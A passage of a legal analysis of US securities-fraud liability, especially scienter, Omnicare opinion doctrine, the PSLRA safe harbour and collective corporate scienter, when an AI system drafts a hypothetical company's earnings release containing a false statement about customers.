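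Proving that a finance chief never formed a view is close to impossible, since they will sincerely say otherwise. The omission argument is more promising because it depends on what the company did. If no one looked at the order book and the model only carried the sentence over, the release implied an inquiry that never took place.

If the model did read the order book and found demand strong, the answer is less clear. *Omnicare* does not require a human to make the inquiry. The test is what a reasonable investor would expect, given the customs of the industry. As investors get used to companies analysing their sales with AI, they may come to expect it, though for now they would probably still expect someone to have checked the result. In *We Believe*, Sale and Langevoort (2016) argue that boards should take more responsibility for disclosures after *Omnicare*, particularly those about legal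 compliance. As a first step, a company could make sure that someone there holds the beliefs it publishes.

The departing customer's notice is a problem for Northvale, but an opinion is not misleading just because the company held back one contrary fact. Kagan's example was a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved. Losing a customer worth 14% of revenue is far more serious, though Northvale could answer that orders from everyone else were growing. It could also call the sentence puffery, the legal term for optimism too vague for investors to rely on.

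Adding "we believe" to the sentence about large customers would help Northvale much less. Kagan observed that investors infer more checking from a specific opinion than from a general one, so "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that someone looked. A statement that no customer above 10% of revenue has given notice is just as specific, and the company's database contradicted it.

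### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Companies get more protection for statements about the future. Forecasts often turn out wrong, and before 1995 investors could easily allege that a company had made a failed forecast recklessly. Congress responded with a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. It protects listed companies and certain others against private suits, but not against the SEC.

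*Ninth Circuit Broadens "Safe Harbor" Protection in Shareholder Suits*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that the safe harbour protects a company that meets any one of three tests. The company can identify the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, the statement can be immaterial, or the plaintiff can fail to prove actual knowledge that it was false. Proof of recklessness, which is enough for an ordinary statement, does not defeat this last protection.

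When the defendant is a company, the U.S. Code also requires the plaintiff to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement and that the same officer actually knew it was false or misleading, regardless of what other employees knew.

None of this protects the sentence in Northvale's release, because whether a customer has already given notice is a question about the past. But suppose the release had forecast that Northvale would keep all its largest customers next year. In version B, the account manager's knowledge would not count, because she is not an executive officer and approved nothing. In version C, the sales vice president might well be an executive officer, because SEC rules extend that term to a vice president in charge of sales. But the vice president did not approve the forecast, and the finance chief, who did, believed it. The forecast would be protected in both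 versions, even though someone at Northvale knew it was wrong.

Northvale could not rely as much on the test for warnings. Models are good at reproducing last quarter's list of risks, but courts have held that a warning is not meaningful if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. "Customers may end their contracts" is therefore a poor warning nine days after the largest customer ended its contract.

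The result is oddest for the chatbot. If it forecasts that Northvale will keep its customers, no executive officer made or approved the forecast, so on a literal reading the plaintiff can never prove what the statute requires. Northvale would then be safer publishing forecasts nobody had reviewed than ones its finance chief had read. A court might well refuse to go that far, but it would need a reason outside the words of the provision, which Congress wrote when people made companies' forecasts.

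## What each person involved knew or recklessly ignored

Northvale made the false statement in its earnings release, and its finance chief probably did too. Whether either committed fraud depends on scienter, which a court assesses separately for each person. The judge in *In re Barclays PLC Securities Litigation* (2024), a New York case about a bank that sold more securities than it had registered, repeated the usual rule that a plaintiff must give a factual basis for each defendant's scienter and cannot rely on guilt by association. So if a colleague lied, a court would judge the colleague's scienter and the finance chief's separately.

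### Knowledge, wilful blindness, recklessness and carelessness

A person has actual knowledge if they know that the statement is false. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. It defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court applied this to Global-Tech's subsidiary, which had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

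A person is reckless if they depart extremely from ordinary care in the face of a known or obvious danger, even if they take no steps to avoid the truth. Less serious failures, including some very poor work, are careless but not fraudulent.

The table gives examples of facts that would tend to show each state of mind.

| Role | Knowledge | Wilful blindness | Recklessness | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
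| Supplied the data | Entered a record knowing it was false | Told staff not to log customer notices until after the release | Kept supplying records they knew were badly out of date | Mistyped a date |
| Configured the system | Knew it could not read customer notices and hid this | Cancelled a test they expected it to fail | Switched off its warnings to save time | Chose a poor template |
| Wrote the prompt | Told the model to conceal a lost customer | Told it not to report problems, suspecting there was one | Pressed for good news from a system known to invent it | Forgot to ask for sources |
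| Reviewed or approved the draft | Had read the notice and let the sentence stand | Suspected a loss and told staff not to discuss it before publication | Approved a draft unread after earlier ones had contained false figures | Read too quickly |
| Signed a filing | Had learned that a figure was false | Refused a briefing on suspected errors | Signed knowing that nobody had checked it | Assumed that a lapsed check was still running |

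Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of what someone was thinking. In *Puchtler v. Barclays PLC* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit listed four kinds of fact that can support a strong inference of scienter: that the defendant gained personally from the fraud, did something deliberately illegal, knew or had access to information that contradicted the statement, or failed to check information they had a duty to monitor.

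Courts don't treat executives as having "access" to information just because they could look it up. If they did, Northvale's finance chief would have access in every version of the example, since a finance chief can presumably open the customer database. In *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), the same appeals court gave little weight to raw loan data that, as far as the complaint showed, nobody had compiled into reports. The customer's notice is the same kind of raw data unless somebody put it in a report that the finance chief received.

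### Is it reckless to publish AI-drafted text without checking it?

No court seems to have decided this for a company's statement to investors, and there are good arguments on both sides.

The argument for recklessness starts with what companies already know. A company that accepts a model supplier's standard terms, which disclaim accuracy, has written notice that the output may be wrong. Judges have been sanctioning lawyers for filing AI-invented citations since 2023, and the press has covered these cases widely. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabrication is a foreseeable consequence of how the models work, which would make it hard for a company's lawyer to claim that no one could have predicted it. The technology's track record supports this better than their mathematical model does.

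Checking can also take little work. At most nine customers can each account for more than 10% of a company's revenue, so somebody at Northvale could have checked the sentence with no more than nine look-ups. The fact was important enough to move the share price by 18%.

On the other hand, foreseeability is mainly a test for negligence. Nearly every way of producing a document has foreseeable errors, including assigning it to a tired analyst, and courts do not call it fraud to publish the analyst's draft after a quick read. Knowing that models sometimes make mistakes does not tell an approver whether a particular sentence is false. At an illustrative rate of one false sentence in a thousand, a release with 60 factual sentences has a 94% chance of being entirely accurate, so it is hard to call the danger obvious. Ordinary care also depends partly on what other companies do, and if many of them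 publish AI drafts after a light review, doing the same is not an extreme departure from ordinary care.

Part of the disagreement is about which decision to judge. At the same error rate, a company that publishes 12 releases over three years without checking any of them has about a 51% chance of publishing at least one false sentence. Someone who decides that nobody will check the drafts accepts that risk, while someone who approves a single release accepts a 6% risk. Many false sentences would not matter to investors, so the chance of a material one is lower in both cases. Liability under Rule 10b-5 depends on the defendant's state of mind when making the particular statement, which favours the approver, though the approver is often the person who decided that nobody would check the drafts.

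Publishing without any check is probably reckless if the approver knows that a model wrote the text and that nobody has checked it, and can see that it states a fact investors would care about. A hurried or badly designed check is usually only careless. Even the finding of recklessness would be contested in the Ninth Circuit, where recent decisions require something close to conscious misconduct.

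Four facts would often matter more than the use of AI as such:

- Earlier errors. Suppose the drafting system invented a contract renewal in the spring, and Northvale's controller caught it. If the finance chief heard about this and changed nothing, the danger was known to them by the autumn, and there is no need to argue about whether it was obvious.
- Warnings. A warning about a particular sentence counts for much more than a standard line at the bottom of every draft asking the reader to verify the contents.
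- Skipped procedures. A rule that someone must compare each claim with its source shows that the company recognised the danger. Missing the check once because of a deadline looks careless, but routinely ticking the box without doing the check looks reckless.
- The kind of error. A figure that contradicts the table on the next page is hard to excuse, whereas a sentence that conflicts with one record in a large database is easy to miss.

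A record of drafts with no known mistakes helps the approver very little unless somebody was checking those drafts for errors.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

The closest court decisions on unchecked AI text involve lawyers who cited cases that do not exist. Judges have punished many of these lawyers, but under different standards, some of which have little to do with intent.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. EDRM's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which the defendants found eight faulty citations in a filing by a plaintiff who had no lawyer and admitted using AI. The court asked whether the plaintiff's conduct was objectively reasonable, a standard under which an honest belief that the cases were real is not a defence.

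Appeals courts have used similar tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, a lawyer named Amarsingh filed a brief with seven citations that ChatGPT had made up, and said she had not intended to misrepresent the law. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned her anyway under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, because its test judges conduct objectively and does not require subjective bad faith. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), two Tennessee lawyers cited more than 24 fake authorities, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The Sixth Circuit found misconduct in how they argued the appeal. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* quotes the judges as writing that any reasonable attorney should know a case is meritless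 if the only authority for it is imaginary.

Courts in New York and some other places require a higher standard, subjective bad faith, when a judge raises Rule 11 sanctions without a motion from the other side. They do so because an opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, while a judge acting alone gives no such chance. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes dropping the bad-faith requirement.

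In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing six invented opinions. Restrepo and colleagues point out that the judge found bad faith because the lawyers consciously avoided signs that the cases were fake and kept vouching for them after the court had questioned whether they existed, not because they had used ChatGPT in the first place.

In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, found three cases with Google's Bard chatbot, which turned out not to exist, and passed them to his own lawyer. The lawyer filed them without checking, believing another lawyer had supplied them. The judge thought this negligent, perhaps grossly negligent, but found no bad faith and imposed no sanction.

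The clearest finding of bad faith came in *Flycatcher*, another New York case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that the defendant's brief had 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer presented false citations again, including in his response to the judge's order to explain himself. He protested that "only" 14 of 60 cases (23%) were invented. The judge struck out the client's filings and entered a default judgment against the client, according to The National Law Review. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the judge in *Heimkes*, which involved several unverified pleadings, also found bad faith and considered the misconduct worse than recklessness.

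A sanction under an objective test is weak evidence that the same conduct would be securities fraud. The judge may have found only that a reasonable lawyer would have checked, and an approver who falls short of that standard is careless but not necessarily reckless. Bad-faith cases are better evidence. Judges have been much more willing to infer a guilty state of mind from a second unchecked filing than from the first, and an executive who keeps publishing unchecked drafts after discovering a false one would be in a similar position to the *Flycatcher* lawyer.

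But two differences make the lawyers' failures look worse than the finance chief's. First, a lawyer owes the court a personal duty to verify what they file. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Sixth Circuit said this duty applies whatever tools the lawyer uses. No similar rule makes a finance chief verify every sentence of an earnings release, although executives must certify annual and quarterly reports. Second, a lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in only a minute or so.

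An appeal in New Mexico is closer to Northvale's situation because the model invented facts. Stephen Aarons, who represented a man convicted of murder, filed a brief containing witnesses and testimony that ChatGPT had fabricated. Only someone who compared the brief with the trial record could have found the errors. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the state's supreme court held him in contempt and imposed a $5,000 sanction. Aarons could have checked the record himself, as Northvale's finance chief could have checked the customer database.

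### Officials who used ChatGPT to sort grants

In the spring of 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose more than 1,400 humanities grants for cancellation. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The model had to answer yes or no and explain in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how the model would interpret the term. The projects it flagged included a whaling museum and an edition of Roman laws.

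McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to a sanctioned lawyer saying "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." She wrote that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because the officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted its answers. She found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox disagreed with the model and spared a grant.

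This part of her reasoning applies well to Northvale. The company could not escape responsibility for the release by blaming its drafting system, and a court looking for the purpose behind a draft would start with the prompt. The complete absence of corrections would also be useful evidence against an approver who claimed to have reviewed every draft. The law firm Sidley, in *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*, reads the decision as a warning to companies that nominal human review may give them little protection.

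But McMahon was not deciding whether anybody had scienter. The officials' purpose was never in doubt because they openly wanted to find grants related to DEI, and Fox defended some of the model's classifications in his testimony, whereas Northvale's finance chief did not want a false sentence. The rule that people answer for their tools attributes the sentence to Northvale, but it does not establish an intent that nobody there had.

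The cancellation letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but DOGE staff had drafted them and typed in his signature. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales. He noticed that some of them gave no reason to cancel and asked Fox to spare those grants, without success. McMahon treated the DOGE officials, rather than McDonald, as the real decision-makers. In a securities case, an approver who did not know where the draft came from could fairly argue that the danger was not obvious, but one who noticed that a statement made no sense and published it anyway would face a serious risk of liability.

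### Executives who delegated the checking

The two Barclays cases are legally the closest to Northvale's because both concern scienter under Rule 10b-5. After a settlement with the SEC in 2017, Barclays lost a privileged status that had let it register securities as it sold them, and it then had to register a fixed amount in advance and stay within it. The bank did not track its sales against that amount and sold about $17.7 billion too much. Investors argued that the executives had vouched for the bank's internal controls while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it had no control for tracking these sales.

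Shareholders got past the motion to dismiss in *In re Barclays PLC Securities Litigation*. The judge reasoned that the executives knew the bank had lost its status and needed a way to track sales, so as the people responsible for compliance, they had a duty to find out whether anyone had built one. The executives called this a leap, and the judge answered that it was "more a tiptoe than a leap". Barclays had set up a working group, but it met twice in more than four years and its only task was to estimate future sales. In the judge's view, the group's existence made the executives' failure more glaring. She contrasted the case with an arithmetic error in a factory's quarterly earnings.

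In March 2025, Judge Lewis Liman dismissed a separate suit by a man who had bet against one of the bank's products (Stempel, 2025, *Barclays Beats Two Lawsuits in US Over $17.7B Issuance Blunder*). The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed in December. The judges accepted that the executives knew the consequences of losing the status. But the complaint did not allege that the executives met the working group regularly, that the group told them controls were missing, or that anyone else who knew had told them. The judges found the innocent explanation stronger, that the executives delegated the job and the group failed to do it.

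The appeals court's order is not binding precedent, and the judges did not discuss the 2024 decision, so another New York judge could still follow either approach. Defendants will cite the appeals court. However, Barclays agreed to a $200 million SEC penalty over the same failure, according to another article on Mondaq.

Suppose Northvale's finance chief had told the finance team to set up checks on AI drafts, and the team never did. Under *Puchtler*, the investor would need evidence linking the finance chief to the failure, such as an email reporting that the checks were not running. Under the 2024 reasoning, it might be enough that the finance chief knew a model wrote the releases, knew that such drafts needed checking, and was responsible for them. That inference is weaker than it was for Barclays, where the missing control concerned securities worth billions that were central to the bank's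 funding, but it is strengthened by the fact that Northvale's finance chief personally approves a release every quarter and can see whether any evidence of checking comes with it.

*Puchtler* also makes it harder to link an executive to the problem if they never ask for a report. Wilful blindness limits this effect, but only if the executive suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

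### Relying on a person and relying on a model

The law does not expect executives to check everything themselves. A finance chief who honestly relies on a competent controller's figures does not intend to deceive anyone and is not ignoring an obvious danger. Good-faith reliance is therefore mostly evidence against scienter rather than a separate defence. When a client relies on a lawyer's advice, courts usually ask whether the client disclosed all the relevant facts, sought advice on the point, was told that the conduct was lawful, and honestly followed the advice. Delaware's corporate statute applies a similar idea to directors' duties to their companies. It protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

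The simplest argument for treating a model the same way is that scienter concerns the defendant's own mind, so a belief can be equally honest whether it came from a controller, a spreadsheet or a model. Companies have relied on accounting software for decades without being thought reckless, and a current model may well make fewer mistakes than a junior analyst.

Relying on a person is reasonable partly for reasons that do not apply to a model. A controller can be fired or sued for a false figure and usually has first-hand knowledge of the accounts. A professional adviser takes responsibility for the advice, while a model's supplier usually does not. The finance chief has also worked with the controller for years, and so has a better idea of the controller's likely mistakes than of a model's.

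These differences make it less reasonable to rely on a model, but they do not turn honest reliance into fraud. If the company has tested the model on its own releases, uses it for a task it does well, and has people check the important facts, relying on it is much like relying on a competent employee. Relying on a model that nobody has tested is more like publishing a stranger's draft. Northvale would also have to accept the model's warnings along with its reassurances, because a person who ignores a warning and keeps the flagged sentence is not relying on the model.

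### The people at Northvale

In version A, nobody involved in the release had actual knowledge, and the finance chief's 20-minute review looks careless at most. That would change if the finance chief knew that the system had misreported customers before, or that nobody ever checked such sentences. The staff who set up the system would matter if a test had shown that it overlooked customer notices and they had hidden the result, but an ordinary bug would show only carelessness.

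In version B, the account manager knew that the customer was leaving, but she did not know what the release would say. Her knowledge alone does not show that she intended to mislead investors, so she has no scienter unless she learned of the false sentence and took some part in getting it published. The finance chief is in much the same position as in version A, but the investor has a better argument for recklessness if Northvale's procedure was to ask account managers about large customers before each release and the finance chief knowingly skipped that step.

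The vice president in version C lied, but perhaps only to Northvale. Someone who falsifies sales records to protect a bonus may want to fool their boss and give no thought to investors. The vice president's scienter depends on whether they knew that the records fed the earnings release, or whether that was too obvious to miss. A senior sales executive at a listed company probably could not have missed it, particularly when the customer accounted for 14% of revenue. The finance chief relied in good faith on records that a senior colleague was responsible for, which is a strong answer to a claim of scienter unless there was some sign that the colleague was lying.

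In Version D, the investor relations manager's culpability depends on what the warning said and what he did with it. If he read that the 14% customer had given notice, he knew that the sentence was false. If he read that the system could not confirm the sentence about large customers, he knew of a specific danger and disregarded it, which is a strong case of recklessness. If he suspected bad news and deliberately left the warning unopened, that is wilful blindness. But if every draft came with the same general reminder to verify the contents, ignoring it was probably only careless. Deleting the warning by hand before the draft reached the finance chief suggests that he wanted to hide it, but its absence is not evidence of concealment if the system automatically drops comments when it exports a document.

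The manager's instruction to make the quarter sound solid is weak evidence by itself, because investor relations staff are paid to present results well. If he also read and removed a specific warning, the instruction would help explain why he removed it. The finance chief, like McDonald, did not know what had happened to the draft before it arrived. Unless they had reason to think the manager hid warnings, they were at most careless.

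## When a company has fraudulent intent: the collective scienter cases

Northvale's finance chief is hard to accuse of anything worse than carelessness in any of the four versions, and the people who may have had scienter did not approve the release. To recover from Northvale, an investor therefore has to persuade a court to attribute to the company either one of those people's scienter or some combination of what several people knew. The Supreme Court has never decided when a court may do this, so the appeals courts have had to make their own rules. The Court mentioned imputation in passing in *Tellabs*. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy linked to loss of smell, it treated the company and its officers as one unit, as Erickson points out.

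### Three theories that go by one name

Lawyers use "collective scienter" loosely, for at least three different arguments.

In the mildest version of collective scienter, somebody lied but the investor cannot yet name the liar, whom Erickson calls the "anonymous fraudster". The company's scienter is then that one human being's scienter.

Another argument combines one person's knowledge with another person's statement. For example, an engineer knows that a product fails, but the chief executive sincerely tells the market that it works. An investor then argues that the company, which employs both, committed fraud. *Being of One Mind* (Roberts, 2015), a paper for securities lawyers, opens with this problem.

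The boldest argument combines what different employees innocently knew. Suppose a Northvale clerk logged a letter from a customer, a lawyer knew that letters of that type end the contract, and an accountant knew that the customer brought in 14% of revenue. Nobody put the three facts together. The investor argues that Northvale knew all three and so knew that its release was false. Some criminal courts have combined employees' knowledge in this way, but fraud requires an intent to deceive, or recklessness close to it, as well as knowledge.

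In version B, the investor would have to combine the account manager's knowledge with the finance chief's approval. In version A, pooling employees' knowledge would not help unless a notice in a database counts as company knowledge.

### The people connected to the statement

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote the rule that other courts quote most often in a suit against INSpire Insurance Solutions, which sold software and claims administration to insurers. Investors alleged that the company praised software that had critical flaws and overstated its results while its executives sold more than 1.5 million shares for about $9.6 million. In December 1998 the company cut its earnings estimates, and its shares fell from $30.81 to $17.63 in a day.

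Judge Garwood (2004), in *Southland Securities Corporation v. Inspire Insurance Solutions Inc*, treated the statements issued in INSpire's name as INSpire's own. But he held that INSpire's scienter depended on the state of mind of the particular officials who make or issue the statement, order or approve it, or "furnish information or language for inclusion therein, or the like". A court should not look to the collective knowledge of all the company's officers and employees.

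Garwood's reasoning in *Southland* came from the common law of fraud. When a wrong depends on an actual state of mind, the individual who makes the false statement or causes it to be made must have that state of mind. Agency law can then make the company liable for what that individual did, but it cannot supply a state of mind that nobody had. Garwood quoted a 1988 New York decision under which a company may know everything its employees know but cannot have a guilty state of mind that no single employee has. He also cited a California decision involving Apple, in which the judge thought it was not enough that one officer made a statement that another officer knew to be false. *Southland* therefore rules out establishing a company's intent by pooling employees' innocent knowledge or by combining one person's knowledge with another's statement.

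The court also rejected "group pleading", in which investors presume that an annual report or press release is the joint work of the senior officers. Investors have to connect each executive to the statement, for example through a signature. A federal trial judge in Texas applied similar reasoning in a case against an oil and gas company, rejecting allegations about "executives" in general or about what was "common knowledge throughout the company", according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District of Texas Dismisses Putative Class Action*. The appeals court revived only a narrow part of the INSpire investors' case, against the company and its chief executive, according to Grabill's *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions*.

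When an AI system drafts a statement, the words "furnish information or language" can cover the person who typed the instructions and perhaps the person who entered the data, whether or not a court would count the model itself.

Garwood also noted a suggestion in an older New York decision about Warner Communications that investors might succeed by showing that management "recklessly failed to set up a procedure" to get correct information to the market. This theory fits AI drafting well, because the worst decision there may be to publish drafts that nobody checks. But it still requires reckless managers, so investors would still have to show that someone was at fault.

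The Fifth Circuit loosened its approach slightly in *Diodes* (2016), where investors alleged that a semiconductor maker had hidden the effects of a labour shortage at its Shanghai plants. A senior position is not normally enough to show that an executive knew something. It can be enough in "special circumstances", and Erickson lists the four that the court identified:

- the company is small, so its executives probably know its daily business;
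- the transaction was important to the company's survival;
- the truth would have been readily apparent to the speaker;
- the defendant's statements contradicted one another.

The investors lost because the court found no such circumstances. Erickson reads the decision as a step towards counting what senior managers know even when they had no link to the statement. But the four circumstances are all evidence about what an executive must have known, so they change how an investor proves knowledge more than whose knowledge counts.

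### Why the Seventh Circuit would not pool mistakes

After the Supreme Court sent *Tellabs* back to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Posner considered the company's scienter separately from its chief executive's in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008). He imagined a clerk in the finance department who accidentally overstates earnings. Colleagues pass the figure up the line in good faith, and senior managers announce it. Even if the managers were careless in missing the error, he wrote, the company would have no scienter.

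Posner thought collective intent was possible. A panel of judges has no single mind, but when all of them agree on a decision, it is fair to call the decision the panel's intent. A company's work, however, is divided among many specialised employees, and a false statement can result from many separate steps, "none of which was both done with scienter and imputable to the company". Under ordinary respondeat superior, the company would be liable for the clerk's mistake because he made it in the course of his job. But if a court called the announcement fraud, it would attribute to the company a state of mind that none of its employees had.

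Version A is almost the same case, with a drafting system in place of the clerk. Posner's passage is probably the best authority Northvale could cite. The investor would have to argue that someone was reckless in setting up, instructing or supervising the system, and that person's recklessness would then supply the missing scienter.

One objection to this rule is that it can reward a company for keeping its speakers ignorant. Erickson argues that a company's structure determines who learns what and when, so a structure that slows the flow of information protects speakers from a finding of scienter and encourages fraud. She would have courts consider that structure when assessing the company's intent.

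The argument for the rule against pooling is that pooling would erase the line between fraud and negligence set in *Hochfelder*. Nearly every false statement by a large company contradicts something that somebody in the company knows. If that were enough, a company would commit fraud whenever it made a false statement because a fact wasn't passed along, which is usually just bad management. The objection to the rule is stronger when the ignorance is deliberate, but a court can then consider the wilful blindness of whoever arranged it, without pooling knowledge.

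### Wrongdoers whom nobody can name

Posner nevertheless let the case against Tellabs go ahead, because he thought a chain of innocent mistakes was very unlikely on the facts alleged. The company's main product, the TITAN 5500 switching system, brought in more than half its sales. In December 2000 Tellabs announced that its successor, the 6500, was "available now", but it shipped none during the roughly six months covered by the suit. Demand for the 5500 was collapsing. Verizon, the largest customer, halved its orders in January 2001, and Tellabs allegedly shipped customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment they had not requested, then leased extra storage space for the returns. Posner compared the two products to Microsoft's Windows XP and Vista, and found it very hard to believe that no senior manager who authorised the statements knew the truth.

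Investors did not have to name that manager at this stage. Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. There would be a strong inference of corporate scienter, because officials who knew enough about the company to see that the announcement was false would have approved it.

The example is often cited in support of collective scienter, but it assumes that at least one unnamed official knew the statement was false. According to Erickson, the Seventh Circuit confirmed in *Pugh v. Tribune* (2008) that it rejects collective scienter. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, held in *Matrix Capital v. BearingPoint* (2009) that a complaint can survive without identifying the guilty employee if its facts strongly suggest that one existed.

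The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, adopted the General Motors example in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008). Dynex had sold bonds backed by loans on mobile homes, and investors alleged that it concealed how badly it had made the loans. The trial judge dismissed the claims against two officers but kept the claim against the company. The appeals court agreed that a claim against a company could survive without claims against its officers, since Congress had not required investors to plead scienter against an "expressly named officer". But it found that these investors had not shown that anyone had scienter, and let them try again. Erickson notes that they would still have needed to identify a specific person with scienter at trial.

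In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit made clear that it expects to use this reasoning rarely. The investors, who lost, pointed to employees who knew that the company's surgical gowns had allegedly failed safety tests, but did not connect those employees to the company's statements about the gowns. The court said investors can ordinarily show a company's scienter by imputing it from the person who made the statement, or from other officers or directors who were involved in spreading the fraud. In "exceedingly rare instances", a statement may be so dramatic that a court can infer collective corporate scienter, but the inference must be of collective fraudulent conduct and not "mere mismanagement".

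The Ninth Circuit has taken a similar view, but more tentatively. In *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri* (2008), a maker of airport bomb detectors assured a merger partner that it was complying with the law and later disclosed possible bribes abroad. The court accepted that a company's statements could be so important and "so dramatically false" that some officials must have known. It thought the general assurances in the merger agreement fell far short of that, and the investors lost.

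The Ninth Circuit has never relied on collective scienter to let a case proceed. In *Nvidia* (2014), it found the company's statement insufficiently dramatic. In an unpublished 2022 decision involving the software company Zendesk, it questioned whether collective scienter was a "viable theory" at all, since the court had endorsed it only in passing remarks. The circuit's model jury instruction on recklessness does not settle the matter either. Its commentary cites *ChinaCast* on imputing an officer's scienter to a company, but that case concerned a chief executive who lied himself.

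The difference between an unnamed liar and a truly collective state of mind can decide a case at trial, but it may have little practical effect at the start of a lawsuit. Erickson observes that an investor can suppose that everyone with a piece of the truth told the same unnamed official, and that most cases settle before anybody asks who the official was.

### Senior officials who let a false statement stand

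The Sixth Circuit (Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee) went furthest towards counting the knowledge of people who had no part in writing the statement. Between 2007 and 2010, the nursing home pharmacy company Omnicare told investors that it was complying with the rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, although its internal audits had allegedly found false billing. Investors argued that Stone, the vice president in charge of the audits, had shared his findings with the leadership (Midpage's *Ansfield v. Omnicare, Inc* summarises the allegations).

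An earlier Sixth Circuit decision had suggested that a company knows whatever any employee knows within the scope of the job. The *Omnicare* judges worried that a company could then be liable because a low-level employee "perhaps in another country, knew something to the contrary". They adopted a middle course from an article by Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal, under which a court may consider the state of mind of three groups of people:

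1. The individual who made the statement.
2. Anyone who, before it came out, authorised, requested, prepared, reviewed or approved it, or furnished information for it.
3. Any high managerial agent or director who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the false statement after it came out.

Some of the wording is close to *Southland*'s, but the last group is broader because it includes high managerial agents. These are senior officials whose state of mind a court may treat as the company's even if they had no part in writing or publishing the statement. The court did not define who is senior enough, saying only that Stone was "potentially" a high managerial agent. It dismissed the case because the investors had not raised a strong inference of scienter, although they had adequately alleged a material falsehood.

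Some other decisions lean the same way. In its *Matrixx* decision, the Ninth Circuit considered what a vice president for research knew about patients who had lost their sense of smell, and grouped him with the chief executive and the chief financial officer as a high-level executive.

The appeals courts for the First, Third, Eighth and Tenth Circuits (based in Boston, Philadelphia, St. Louis and Denver) have declined to decide whether collective scienter exists, mostly because the investors would have lost anyway. Erickson believes every circuit that has addressed the question is moving towards the high managerial agent approach. The decisions she collects show some movement towards it, but a 2023 appeal in Atlanta and a 2026 trial in Dallas point away from it.

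### Employees whose fraud fed the statement

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had to decide whether a company has fraudulent intent when employees knowingly produce false figures and innocent executives publish them. Tupperware owned a Mexican cosmetics business called Fuller, whose independent saleswomen bought and resold its products. Investors alleged that Fuller's managers shipped the saleswomen more than they had ordered and recorded the excess as revenue, though they knew much of it would be returned. The fake sales allegedly made up as much as 60% of Fuller's recorded revenue and helped overstate Tupperware's 2018 net income by 38%. Tupperware's shares fell 35% when the truth emerged and another 45% a few months later.

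The investors in *In re Tupperware Brands Corporation Securities Litigation* relied on the scienter of three lower-ranking officials, including the head of Fuller and the group president for Latin America. Nobody argued that Tupperware's chief executives or finance chiefs had scienter. Judge Grant (2023) assumed that all three officials had scienter and still dismissed the claim.

The investors proposed that courts impute an official's scienter whenever the official's fraud was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the false statement. *Southland* gave this some support by referring to a person "being a cause of the making" of a misrepresentation. Grant rejected the proposal and required the official to be responsible for the statement itself, by ordering or approving it, furnishing information or language for it, or something similar. Responsibility for the fraud that made the statement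 false is not enough.

Two former employees said that the head of Fuller approved the subsidiary's figures before they reached headquarters, as common sense suggests. But the complaint did not explain how a divisional sales director or a human resources executive would know about financial reporting, or describe how Tupperware prepared its accounts, so Grant would not assume they were right. She also required a separate link to each false statement, so approving a sales total did not connect the head of Fuller to the chief executive's optimistic explanation of that total on a call. She contrasted these allegations with a Georgia case in which insiders alleged that a division president personally certified the figures every quarter.

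The investors also asked the court to adopt *Omnicare*'s rule about senior officials who tolerate a falsehood after it is published. Grant refused, because tolerating a published statement differs from ordering or approving it beforehand. The opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent. The court later declined to rehear the case, as Law360 reported in *11th Circuit Won't Rehear Tupperware Securities Fraud Case, Denies Investor Petition* (2023).

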